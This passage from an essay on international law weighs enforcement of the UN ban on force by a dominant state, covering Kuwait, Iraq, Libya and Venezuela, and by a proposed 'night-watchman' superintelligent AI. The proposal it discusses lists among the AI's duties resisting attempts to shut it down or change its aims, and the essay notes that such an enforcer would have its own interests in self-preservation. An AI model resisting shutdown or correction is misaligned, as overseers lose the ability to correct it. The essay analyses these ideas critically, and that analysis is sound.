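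Hathaway and Shapiro call the broader method "outcasting", a term they introduced in a 2011 article for denying a lawbreaker the benefits of co-operation instead of using force against it. Their historical example is medieval Iceland, which had courts but no police. A man outlawed by the court lost the law's protection, and his neighbours could refuse him food and shelter or even kill him. Modern international law uses outcasting without the violence. If a member of the World Trade Organization loses a case and does not comply, the organisation can authorise the injured country to raise tariffs on that member's goods by an equivalent amount. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required its members to stop trading ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

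Outcasting works when the offender values membership and the other members can do without the offender. The second condition failed with Russia. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut major Russian banks off from the main international payment messaging system. The Council of Europe expelled Russia. But China and India bought far more Russian oil, and the Russian economy shrank slightly in 2022, then grew again. Casting out the United States or China would be even harder.

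Outcasting hurts a state only when many governments agree to exclude it. This makes outcasting weaker, but it also protects against false accusations, because the accuser may find few others willing to act. A single enforcer could punish aggressors that outcasting can't reach, but it could also punish a state that everyone else thought innocent.

### Is Article 2(4) dead?

In 1970 the law professor Thomas Franck argued in *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* that "only the words remain" of the Charter's ban on force. By his count there had been about a hundred outbreaks of hostilities between states in 25 years, and the collective enforcement that the Charter promised had hardly ever happened. Franck blamed changes that the drafters had not foreseen. Outside powers were fighting through rebels and proxies, which made it hard to say who had attacked whom. Nuclear missiles made it seem suicidal to wait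 for an attack before using force. The superpowers used regional organisations to excuse intervening in nearby countries, as the United States had done in the Dominican Republic in 1965 and the Soviet Union in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Above all, he thought, states had decided that their interests mattered more than the rule.

Louis Henkin, another American law professor, replied the next year in *The Reports of the Death of Article 2(4) Are Greatly Exaggerated*. He complained that Franck judged the law by "looking only at its failures". Wars that governments considered and rejected leave little trace, and Henkin thought traditional war between states had become less frequent and less likely. He accepted that enforcement had failed, but argued that Article 2(4) was also meant to set a standard of conduct and that governments still treated it as one. He thought it dangerous for lawyers to declare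 it dead, because that would give governments permission to ignore it.

Later events supported Henkin's view for a while. In 2003 Franck acknowledged that he had declared the rule dead too soon, then declared it dead again after the invasion of Iraq. He wrote that the United States was offering the world a system in which global security would depend on American power and discretion.

Some of the rule's best-known defenders are now among the most worried about it. In *Might Unmakes Right*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) warn of a "catastrophic collapse" and point to President Trump's threats to take territory. In an article excerpted in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025), Fazal describes the norm against conquest as a crumbling pillar and fears above all that other governments will recognise Russia's gains. An essay carried by The Greek Courier (2026) describes the American attack on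 Venezuela in January 2026 as a revival of "might makes right". It argues that drug trafficking is not an armed attack and that Nicolás Maduro's crimes could not justify bombing his country.

Others think the norms began to weaken earlier. Kalpakian (2019), in *The decline of the territorial integrity norm (1947-2018)*, reviewed border changes made without consent since 1945 and concluded that inconsistent and self-serving application had already left the rule powerless. Zürn (2026), in *International Orders and the Return of War*, describes the decline in interstate war after the Cold War as temporary and contingent, made possible partly by American hegemony, and always highly selective.

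Goettlich comes closest to Henkin's side. He argues that the nineteenth century was never lawless, so the present rule against conquest is more likely to change than to vanish. States might, for example, go on condemning conquest in general while accepting it in some regions or against some kinds of government. That is more plausible than states accepting conquest everywhere, but the rule would no longer protect the countries left outside it.

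Henkin was right that a list of violations cannot show that a rule is dead. But his argument makes it too easy to treat almost any period without a world war as a success for Article 2(4). Looking at how governments behave around each breach helps distinguish a dying rule from one that states often break.

| Evidence | If states often break the rule | If the rule is dying |
|---|---|---|
| The violator's explanation | It denies the facts or claims an exception | It claims a right to take land, or stops explaining |
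| Other governments' reactions | They criticise friends as well as enemies | They follow their alliances or keep quiet |
| Recognition of conquests | Rare, even after decades | Spreads beyond the conqueror's allies |
| New claims | Most fighting concerns old disputes | States reopen borders settled long ago |
| Small states' precautions | They rely partly on the law | They rely on arms, patrons or nuclear weapons |

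The recent evidence is mixed. Russia claimed self-defence in Ukraine and the United States claimed it in Iran, so both still appealed to an exception in the rules. But Trump gave no serious legal argument for his 2025 threats against Greenland, whose ownership had been settled for nearly a century. The United States recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020. Hardly any government has followed it on the Golan, but France and others have moved towards Morocco's position on Western Sahara. Most land borders remain peaceful. Finland and Sweden joined NATO after Russia's invasion, having stayed out of military alliances for decades, so at least two careful governments no longer thought the law protected them enough.

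Votes in the General Assembly are harder to interpret. In March 2022, 141 states supported a resolution calling on Russia to leave Ukraine. In February 2025 only 93 supported a similar resolution, and the United States voted against it. The texts differed and some governments were tired of the war, but the legality of the invasion had not changed. If many governments changed their votes because the United States did, some of the original 141 votes probably reflected American influence too, which makes them weaker evidence of support for the rule than they seemed at the time.

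## One dominant state as enforcer: the United States after 1990

For about two decades after the Cold War, the United States came closer than any other country has to policing the world. It accounted for a third to a half of global military spending, and no rival could stop it from fighting a smaller state. Vagts (2001), in *Hegemonic International Law*, wrote that for the first time one state could send its forces anywhere with little risk of serious consequences.

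But American power was never complete. Russia and China had nuclear weapons, so the United States did not fight for Georgia in 2008 or for Ukraine later. It needed other countries' bases, money and votes, and its presidents had to answer to voters. It also stayed out of many wars, including the one that began when Rwanda and Uganda invaded Congo in 1998. A dominant AI enforcer would be free of most of these limits, so the American record probably understates how easily such an enforcer could break the rules itself. The record is a poorer guide to how many victims the enforcer would protect, since the United States ignored some victims partly because of the burden of intervening.

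### Kuwait: an invasion reversed

When Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, Kuwait asked for help, so the United States could have acted in collective self-defence without the Security Council. Hakimi and Cogan (2025), in *The End of the U.S.-Backed International Order*, point out that it went to the Council anyway. In November the Council authorised states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. The American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for over five weeks, then drove them out in four days of ground fighting.

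President George H. W. Bush ended the war after driving Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. He and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote that marching on Baghdad would have exceeded the UN mandate and destroyed the precedent they hoped to set. They also feared a long occupation. Bush had encouraged Iraqis to overthrow Saddam Hussein, but when they rose up in March he let Saddam's army crush them. An enforcer of a minimal order would have done much the same, because it protects borders but doesn't protect people from their own government.

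The Kuwait operation is the best evidence for a dominant state as enforcer, despite its flaws. The United States cut its aid to Yemen after the vote. Together with Britain and France, it later banned Iraqi aircraft from parts of northern and southern Iraq, citing a resolution that condemned repression there but did not authorise force. But the coalition restored Kuwait's independence, took no land and kept to the main terms of its mandate. It also depended on many other governments, which paid most of the war's roughly $61 billion cost, and Saudi Arabia provided the main bases.

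### Iraq: old resolutions as permission

The 1991 ceasefire resolution required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but Saddam's government obstructed UN inspectors for years. In November 2002 the Council unanimously found Iraq in "material breach", gave it a final opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences". It left out "all necessary means", its usual phrase for authorising force. The American ambassador assured the other members that the text contained no "hidden triggers".

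Early in 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain sought another Security Council resolution. *Hegemonic International Law Revisited* (Alvarez, 2003) cites reports that the campaign for the Council's permission included economic threats against even its weakest members. The three governments gave up on the resolution when France threatened a veto and they could not find nine votes. The invasion began on 20 March.

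The United States and Britain argued that they had a legal basis for using force because the Council had already given permission. Its 1990 resolution had authorised force to free Kuwait and also to "restore international peace and security in the area". In their view, the ceasefire had only suspended this authority, so Iraq's breach of the ceasefire revived it. Critics replied that the Council had set the terms of the ceasefire and reserved any further steps for itself.

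Lord Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, publicly endorsed the revival argument. But ten days earlier he had advised the prime minister in confidence that a new resolution would be the safest legal course. He also reported that the Americans believed each state could judge for itself whether Iraq was in breach, and that he knew of no other government that agreed.

Inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion. In May 2003 the Council recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers and called on them to look after the Iraqi people's welfare. Skordas, in *Hegemonic Intervention as Legitimate Use of Force*, argues that the international community confers legitimacy on a leading power's use of force even when it appears illegal. The May resolution partly fits that description, but governments may simply have been making the best of an occupation they could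 not end.

### Libya: a mandate to protect civilians

In March 2011 the army of Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, was closing in on Benghazi, the main city held by rebels. He had promised to show them no mercy, and the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone. The Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour and five, including Russia and China, abstained.

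Air strikes stopped the advance on Benghazi within days, but the campaign lasted seven months. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force. They added that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power and that NATO must continue its operations while he remained. France sent weapons to the rebels despite an arms embargo, arguing that the mandate allowed it. In October NATO aircraft hit Gaddafi's convoy as he fled, and rebels captured and killed him.

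Defenders of the campaign say that nobody could have protected civilians while Gaddafi's army was shelling cities such as Misrata. This was a good argument in the spring of 2011, but it is much harder to apply to the autumn, when rebels were besieging Gaddafi's home town of Sirte and NATO was bombing its defenders. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into regime change.

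The Libya mandate had no end date. A country that thought NATO had gone too far would have needed a new resolution to end it, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed that resolution. In 1993, the legal scholar David Caron had called this problem the "reverse veto". The Council ended the mandate only after Gaddafi's death. Russia then cited Libya when it blocked resolutions on Syria, though it also had an ally there to protect.

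### The seizure of Venezuela's president

On 3 January 2026, American aircraft bombed Venezuelan air defences while special forces, reportedly with help from an AI model, raided President Nicolás Maduro's compound in Caracas. They flew him and his wife to New York to face drug-trafficking and weapons charges. The Venezuelan interior minister said at least 100 people died. President Trump said the United States would "run" the country until a transition. Khachatryan notes in *Illegality without Consequences* that Trump tied this to plans for American companies to restart oil production and recover their costs from the oil.

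Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, called the raid a "law enforcement operation". He said Maduro was not a legitimate head of state and cited the 1989 arrest of Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler (UN News, 2026).

These arguments are weak. Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela* explains that a state may not arrest people on foreign soil without the other state's consent. After Israeli agents abducted Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the Security Council, with American support, asked Israel to make reparation. A rigged election doesn't change this, because consent has to come from the government that actually controls the territory. A serving head of state is also immune from arrest by other countries. In Panama the United States had at least claimed an invitation from the elected president and pointed to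 the killing of an American serviceman, but the General Assembly still condemned the invasion.

Washington had already used self-defence to justify more than thirty strikes on boats allegedly carrying drugs, but drug trafficking is not an armed attack. Just Security points out that drug deaths come at the end of a long chain of sales, mostly by people with no connection to the original cartel, to buyers who choose to take the drugs.

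Before the raid, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote a 22-page opinion for the White House. According to AP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026), its lawyers concluded that the operation would serve important national interests and would not be a war "in the constitutional sense". They were applying a test for when a president needs approval from Congress. The Church of the Brethren quotes them as accepting that the raid would be "an armed conflict under international law", but they did not decide whether international law permitted it. They relied heavily on a 1989 opinion that a president may override Article 2(4) under American law. Under the law of treaties, however, a state can't use its domestic law to excuse a breach.

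Thomas Lee, a law professor and former Pentagon lawyer, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Trump OLC’s Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* (2026) that the US government had plausible legal arguments and should have made them. He says it could have extended the "unwilling or unable" doctrine to a leader who backed armed drug traffickers, relied on the approval of Venezuela's opposition, or cited the regime's crimes against humanity. For the second argument, he points to 1994, when the United States acted on behalf of Haiti's ousted president. That example helps less than Lee suggests, because the UN Security Council had authorised force in Haiti. The other two arguments would stretch exceptions that many states already reject.

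Reactions at the Council's emergency meeting, collected in Just Security's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries’ Reactions to Operation Absolute Resolve to Capture Maduro*, ranged from praise to accusations of aggression. Brazil, Mexico, Chile and Colombia condemned the raid, while Argentina praised Trump's determination. Britain called Maduro's claim to power fraudulent and reaffirmed its support for the Charter without saying whether the United States had broken it. France's envoy said the raid ran counter to the ban on force, although President Emmanuel Macron had endorsed the capture, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Denmark warned of a dangerous precedent at a time when Trump was again threatening to take Greenland, a Danish territory. Russia objected to the United States acting as "some kind of a supreme judge".

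### Hegemonic international law

Lawyers had been asking since the turn of the century how a dominant state would change international law. Vagts used the term "hegemonic international law" for rules adapted to a hegemon, or leading power. These rules discard or heavily qualify the equality of states, and with it the rule against intervention. The hegemon stays out of treaties that would constrain it but declares the parts it likes to be customary law. It still needs some law, because trade depends on rules and weaker states have to know what it expects of them.

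One of Vagts's examples is Cuba, which consented in a 1903 treaty to American intervention to preserve Cuban independence and maintain a government "adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty". The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later justified Nazi domination of Europe, saw that this vague wording favored the stronger party, which would decide what it meant. Vagts thought it still uncertain whether the United States would become a hegemon in this sense.

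Alvarez argued that the Security Council could also produce hegemonic law. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and tighten border controls. It took many of these duties from a treaty that few states had yet joined, but left out much of the treaty's protection for accused people. The Council also listed individuals whose assets states had to freeze. The United States had proposed most of the roughly 200 names, and other governments complained that it hadn't explained its criteria. Alvarez observed that this kind of hegemony "leaves no fingerprints", because the orders came from the Council rather than from the United States.

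*International Law in Times of Hegemony* (Krisch, 2005) finds a recurring pattern in Spanish, British and American dominance. The leading state uses international law where it helps, withdraws from it where it constrains, and tries to replace it with domestic law, which suits a hierarchy better. An earlier version, *Imperial International Law* (Krisch, 2004), gives the example of a 1996 American law that removed immunity in American courts from governments the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. Trying Maduro under American drug laws fits this pattern closely.

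The legal scholar Gerry Simpson uses the term "legalised hegemony" for an order in which a group of great powers holds privileges, such as the veto of the Security Council's permanent members, that other states accept as part of the law. These powers treat one another as equals, so each can restrain the rest. Hurd (2016), in *UN Security Council*, calls the Council a "compromised hegemon" because it has unlimited legal authority but can use it only when the great powers agree, whereas a dominant enforcer would have that authority without needing their agreement.

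### What a hegemon provides

International law grew a great deal while the United States was dominant, and critics of American power have to explain why. Anderson argues that American dominance helped make this growth possible. American protection gave much of the world security, so governments could support the UN's ideals without having to rely on the UN to defend them. Even some countries outside American alliances benefited, for example from safe shipping lanes. He warns that people who want to end American dominance are less likely to get an order of equal states than a competition in which rising powers such as China pursue narrow commercial interests and collective institutions wither.

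Hakimi and Cogan make a related case, though they dislike American dominance and list its abuses. They argue that law has authority but depends on a powerful state to carry out its rules, and that the state gains authority by working through law. The United States gave more than $21 billion to 179 international bodies in 2022. Its alliances protected the territory of dozens of states that couldn't have defended themselves. Even when the United States took positions that most other governments rejected, it usually gave legal reasons that they could assess.

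On this view, the United States should be compared with no world police at all, since that may be the real alternative, rather than with an impartial force. Kuwait would probably still be an Iraqi province if the United States had not intervened. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is weaker support, because there the United States itself breached the non-aggression norm. The argument also works best for a hegemon that benefits from a stable world and knows it, and it offers other countries no remedy if the hegemon changes its mind.

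### The argument against a single enforcer

The case against relying on one enforcer has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The enforcer decides what the rule means.
2. It has interests in the outcome.
3. No one can enforce the rule against it.
4. So, in practice, the rule comes to bind everyone else.

| | Kuwait | Iraq | Libya | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the enforcer decide what the rule meant? | Partly; the Council set the aim and the deadline | Yes, without a majority of the Council | Yes, once the bombing began | Yes |
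| Did it have interests in the outcome? | Yes: oil supplies and Saudi Arabia's security | Yes: removing a hostile government | Some, though France and Britain pushed harder | Yes: drugs, oil and regional influence |
| Could anyone enforce the rule against it? | It kept to the main terms | No, though some allies refused to help | No, and a veto protected the mandate | No |
| Did the rule bind only others? | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

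The table shows that the same country can enforce the ban on force in one decade and break it in another. It doesn't show a steady decline in US compliance, because the United States had invaded Panama without the Council's approval before it freed Kuwait. The episodes are also not a random sample.

Every legal system gives someone the last word, which is an obvious objection to the first premise. Citizens have to obey a supreme court even when it misreads the constitution. But courts need other people to carry out their rulings, and judges are supposed to step aside when they have a stake in a case. Neither check applied to the United States in 2003, when it interpreted the Security Council resolutions on Iraq, wanted the war and commanded the army.

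Clearer rules would narrow the enforcer's discretion. The order for Iraq to leave Kuwait by 15 January needed very little interpretation, but the resolution that set this deadline also contained the vague phrase about peace in the area that American and British lawyers relied on twelve years later. Drafters would have to keep such phrases out of every mandate, including those written in a hurry during a crisis.

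An enforcer with no interests of its own might not bother to enforce. The United States had strong reasons to rescue Kuwait and few to stop the war in Congo, and it acted accordingly. A rich and secure country also gains from stable borders, so its interests can favour the rule. The premise still holds, because the interests that motivate an enforcer also determine which victims it considers worth saving. In Venezuela, US interests also gave rise to a grievance, because the government had unlawfully expropriated foreign oil companies in 2007, but that gave the United States no right to use force.

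The third premise is too strong as a description of the United States. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory in 2003, which forced a change of plan. The insurgency after the invasion killed thousands of American soldiers and made later presidents more cautious. Khachatryan suggests that after Venezuela, allies could say precisely which rule the United States broke, refuse to recognise political changes it imposed by force, and limit the intelligence and bases they provide for unlawful operations. Britain had reportedly stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats in 2025.

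All of these give a state more to lose from a breach, but none stopped the invasion of Iraq or the raid on Caracas. The United States holds that any unlawful force justifies self-defence. On that view, Venezuela could have lawfully fought back and asked other states to join it, but no government came to its aid. That right offers little protection against the strongest military in the world, and it would offer even less against a dominant enforcer that didn't depend on other states for bases.

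Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because an enforcer might choose to obey the rules. Krisch, drawing on the political scientist Lisa Martin, gives two reasons why a dominant state might accept shared rules. Weaker states obey more willingly when they have a say in the rules, so the dominant state has less need to force them. Rules that others accept are also likely to outlast the dominant state's decline. Bush showed such restraint when he decided not to march on Baghdad, partly in the hope of setting a lasting precedent.

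Those incentives depend on enforcement taking substantial resources and on the enforcer being likely to decline. An enforcer with a decisive strategic advantage would expect to keep its lead, and advanced AI might let it coerce others with little effort. The ban on force also rests partly on reciprocity, because governments accept limits on their own wars so that others will accept the same limits. Krisch observes that a state no one can seriously threaten has less need for this reciprocity. Its self-restraint would then depend almost entirely on its values.

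The claim that the rule binds everyone else also needs qualifying. A hegemon can exempt its friends, as the United States did when Indonesia invaded East Timor. Its own breaches also make it easier for rivals to break the rule. Russia cited Kosovo when it annexed Crimea, and Khachatryan argues that a country that stretches self-defence becomes less persuasive when it condemns others for doing the same. The rule may therefore weaken for everyone, including the hegemon's enemies. A dominant enforcer could prevent that by crushing anyone who followed its example, so the claim would be more accurate for such an enforcer than it ever was for the United States.

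### Do other states lose the habit?

If one country stops most invasions, other governments may have less reason to maintain armies that could help stop them, or to work out for themselves who attacked whom. Anderson's account implies something like this.

Eleven weeks into the Libya campaign, Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, complained that many allies were running short of munitions against a poorly armed opponent and that the United States had to make up the difference. European governments had cut their forces after the Cold War. American protection made those cuts safer, but the Soviet Union's collapse would have encouraged them anyway.

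The effect on judgement is harder to measure, though some governments may have followed Washington when it changed sides on Ukraine in the General Assembly. Hathaway and Patrick observe that states that use force loudly explain their permissive readings of the law, while other states tend to stay silent or get less attention. They propose a coalition of "Friends of the Charter" from all regions to defend its basic rules. They also doubt that any other power is ready to take over the American role.

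But many of these habits were weak before American dominance. Other countries did little for East Timor in 1975 or Iran in 1980, so the United States can't have destroyed a strong tradition of collective defence. Habits can also recover. European governments increased their aid to Ukraine when American support fell away in 2025, though they struggled to replace some American weapons and intelligence.

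That recovery was possible because European governments still had armies, arms factories and spies of their own. Under a dominant enforcer, states might let these run down over several decades of peace, or the enforcer might require them to disarm. If the enforcer then stopped protecting them, or attacked one of them, they would have to rebuild their defences before they could help each other.

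## Whether an AI could judge violations impartially

Critics of relying on a single enforcer object first that the enforcer decides what the rule means and has interests in the outcome. Supporters of an AI enforcer hope that it could apply the same rule to everyone because it would have no stake in resources such as oil.

### The night-watchman proposal

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* sets out one version of the idea. Its author works on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, and wrote the post after a week at the research group Forethought, which has not endorsed it. The author later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered a very similar plan in 2022. The name refers to the night-watchman state, a concept in political theory popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Such a state protects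 people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force and does almost nothing else. The post applies this idea to relations between countries.

It assumes that the United States and China are racing to build a superhuman AI, that AI systems will take over most important decisions within a year or two, and that researchers have learned to make them trustworthy. The night watchman could then be central to a treaty that ends the race. The major powers would first agree on a document listing the watchman's duties, much like a model specification. They would also watch its training closely enough to confirm that nobody had added secret instructions.

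Its duties would include:

- stopping countries from invading one another
- preventing catastrophes such as a genocide or the release of an engineered virus
- preventing extortion in negotiations between countries
- blocking or inspecting any other ASI that could rival it
- resisting attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except by an agreed procedure
- stopping countries from claiming large parts of space too early
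- preventing outcomes that nobody could later reverse, such as a dictatorship enforced by AI

An order that covers genocide and dictatorship is more than minimal. Governments usually commit genocide against people under their own rule, and a dictatorship is an internal arrangement, so the AI would have to judge domestic affairs as well as invasions.

According to the post, the AI would keep the peace mostly by warning people. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Moscow that the attack could not succeed. If Russia attacked anyway, the AI would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would keep improving itself to stay ahead of rivals, which would also let it allow other countries to have more powerful AI systems. It might pay for this by taking part in the world economy.

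Poland is an easy example because its borders are settled. The post suggests several methods for unclear cases. Governments could write compromises into the treaty, perhaps including the carve-out for Taiwan. A panel of humans, AIs or humans with AI advisers could rule on later disputes, as courts do. The AI could instead simulate a panel and follow whatever agreement its members would reach. Or it could work out a fair bargain between the world powers "in proportion to how much power they have".

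That last method would let the great powers influence what the rules mean. Suppose the United States and Venezuela disagreed about whether a raid to arrest a president counts as force. A bargain weighted by power would favour the American answer, even though the ban on force matters most to countries that can't defend themselves. Such a bargain could make a great power's conduct lawful, while a veto can only shield it from punishment.

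The procedure for changing the AI's duties has a similar bias, since it requires a consensus of the major powers but no wider vote, which amending the Charter does require. The author doesn't want the document to name the United States and China, because other countries may matter more in a century. The privileged group could then change over time, but the procedure would still favor whichever countries were in it.

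The author's practical reason for favouring the major powers is that they could stop anyone from building the night watchman. The smaller states at San Francisco accepted the veto for much the same reason.

### Would powerful states accept a better judge?

One reader commented that the plan was very close in spirit to "the US wanting to be world policeman" while promising to respect other countries' sovereignty. The reader thought an AI might do better because its promises might be more credible, its judgement harder to sway, and its enforcement less open to abuse. The reader thought the safeguard against abuse might matter a lot but was doubtful about the impartial judgement, because powerful actors have rarely deferred to impartial judges even when they could have found some.

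History mostly supports this doubt. The United States withdrew from the Nicaragua case and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment. China refused to take part in the Philippines' arbitration case over the South China Sea and rejected the 2016 award. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, but Russia continued it.

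Great powers sometimes accept a ruling. After the American Civil War, Britain let arbitrators decide whether it owed compensation for damage done by Confederate warships built in British ports, and it paid the $15.5 million they awarded in 1872. But the dispute was over money, and both governments wanted to end it.

If governments reject judges because they don't want to lose, a more impartial judge won't change their minds. An AI that nobody could resist wouldn't need their consent, but it would succeed because of its power rather than its impartiality. Its impartiality would matter most earlier, when governments were deciding whether to let anyone build it. Another reader doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort. A third argued that an AI trained to be a good watchman would probably acquire many other values too, and that governments would realise this and not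 trust it to be neutral.

### The interests of an AI enforcer

This proposal would give an AI interests of its own, even though it would have no voters or oil companies to please. It would have to preserve itself, prevent rivals and find the resources to keep improving. If most of its computers were in Texas, an attack on Texas would threaten its work far more than an attack on Chad would. If it traded in the world economy, it would also depend on the countries that supplied its chips and electricity. These interests could influence its decisions even if its designers had no political aims.

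Engineers could reduce the problem by spreading the computers across many countries. The problem would be harder to remove from cases about rival AI systems. If a government says a new data centre is for weather forecasting, and the night watchman suspects it is for training an ASI, the night watchman would be both accuser and judge. A rule like the Charter's duty to abstain could send these cases to a separate panel. But a panel that worked slowly or trusted the government too much might let a rival emerge, which is the danger the author considers greatest.

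### What an AI could find out, and what it would have to choose

An AI enforcer's clearest advantage would be in establishing facts. In the oil platforms case, the United States couldn't prove that Iran had laid the mine that damaged an American ship. Russia and Georgia fought in August 2008, but an inquiry commissioned by the European Union didn't report until September 2009. It found that Georgia's shelling of the town of Tskhinvali had started the open fighting and that much of Russia's response went far beyond defence. An AI with satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages might reconstruct such events within hours. It would need its own sensors, though, because a government that supplied the images could leave some out.

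Troop movements are easier to detect than intentions. In early 2022 everyone could see the Russian forces around Ukraine. American and British officials expected an invasion, while many French and German officials did not. An AI might have made a better prediction. But Article 51 sets no probability threshold, so if the AI put the chance of an attack at 70 per cent, someone would still have to decide whether that was high enough to treat the attack as imminent.

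An AI could also apply the same reading of the law to every state. It would have demanded that Iraq withdraw from Iran as well as Kuwait, even though Iran was unpopular. This would remedy selective enforcement, one of the worst faults in the Charter's record.

The Charter's text does not specify where borders run or how early the right of self-defence begins, so an AI could not find every answer there. More research could settle some disputes, for example by finding a forgotten boundary map. But it would not settle the dispute over anticipatory self-defence, because governments already know the text of Article 51 and disagree about what it should permit. One reader of the night-watchman post asked what the AI should do if China sent police to Taiwan to arrest people, or if an ethnic group facing genocide tried to secede. An AI that answered such questions would be making law. Kolt (2026),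 in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle as AI systems take on this work.

### Testing models by swapping the countries

Researchers can test a language model for even-handedness by giving it the same case twice, with the two countries' names swapped. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) did this with seven publicly downloadable models developed in the United States, Europe and China. Researchers in international law helped write its 61 fictional future scenarios, which covered war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide, aggression and violations at sea. The models had to classify each act under international law, rate its severity, and argue for each side.

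The researchers used 32 pairs of countries, half of them in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The other half were controls, either fictional countries or real ones with no notable recent conflict, such as France and Germany. Another AI model compared each pair of answers and scored their unevenness from 0 to 15, and two people checked a sample.

Every model was less even-handed about the rivals than about the controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Average scores across models were highest for China and Taiwan (5.33) and Russia and Ukraine (5.24), and lowest for Ethiopia and Eritrea (2.89). The extra unevenness showed most in loaded wording, followed by how the models assigned responsibility and portrayed harm.

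Some of this was ordinary inconsistency, since the answers also changed when the researchers reworded only the opening sentence. Swapping the countries added another 1.24 points for the rivals but only 0.57 for the controls. Some differences might also be legally justified, because it matters in law whether Taiwan is a state. The main result still held when the researchers left out pairs involving contested statehood.

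The two Qwen models had a more basic problem. In 22.3 per cent of the rival pairs for one model and 14.2 per cent for the other, the model rejected the scenario as false or implausible when one country was the attacker but accepted it when its rival was. An enforcer that rejects reports of a particular country's attacks would never apply the law to them.

These results are a warning about current models, but they don't prove that an AI can't be even-handed. Only five of the 61 scenarios concerned aggression, and the tests were only in English, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low. In the two model families tested at different sizes, the larger model was more even-handed, although OpenAI's larger model scored well partly because it often refused to answer either version.

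Designers could hide the countries' names from an AI judge, as some examiners hide the names of students. This might work for a clash between ships at sea. It would work less well for a dispute over Crimea, because the judge needs the peninsula's history to decide who owns it, and that history would identify the countries.

### The same question in another language

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested three more recent commercial models: GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model rated its agreement with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, ten times per statement in each of 112 languages, giving 67,200 answers in total. Half the statements favoured Russia, including one that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO. The score was average agreement with the Russian side minus average agreement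 with the Ukrainian side, so −100 would mean complete agreement with Ukraine.

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The score was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. When Chupilkin matched languages to the countries that use them officially, the scores tended to follow how those countries had voted on Ukraine in the General Assembly, with a moderate correlation of 0.38.

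This doesn't mean the models would call Russia the victim if asked in Russian. The statements mixed legal claims with political ones, such as whether sanctions were justified, and the weak lean in Sango might partly reflect poor understanding of a language with little written text. There is also no neutral score to compare the models with. One of the Ukrainian statements cites Ukraine's internationally recognised borders, which is a strong legal argument, so a model that agreed equally with both sides would get some of the law wrong.

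Other tests have found that models' answers about territorial disputes can depend on the language of the question. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found that 15 of 17 models took inconsistent positions on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored zero out of ten in both languages, so a model can fail such a test while behaving much the same in each. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), a Korean model supported Korea's claim to the islands that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima, whatever the language of the question.

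Telling a model to be fair may not make it impartial. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that simple instructions to be fair did little to reduce older models' preference for particular countries' versions of history.

### Simulated judges

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with 31 American federal judges who had decided the same simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions. The judges were more easily swayed than the model by factors that were supposed to be legally irrelevant.

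A newspaper column quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* observed that the model's stricter adherence to precedent could show either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom. There is a good case for such strictness in applying the ban on force, because many aggressors have a sympathetic story. But it requires precedents, and the International Court of Justice has decided only a few cases on the use of force. Each judgment formally binds only the countries involved.

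The night-watchman post's idea of a simulated panel has been partly tested. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had six families of models draft constitutions for an imaginary community of AIs. In each session, one model played every member of the assembly, including an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian. The drafts shared a core of basic protections, but each family also had its own recurring priorities. Freedom of thought and expression took up half of one family's clauses and 12 per cent of another's. Some simulated members also lost their distinct personalities or became too agreeable. A simulated panel might therefore sound diverse but still reflect the leanings of a single model, so the choice of model could influence its rulings much as the choice of judges does.

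### Knowing the law of war and following it

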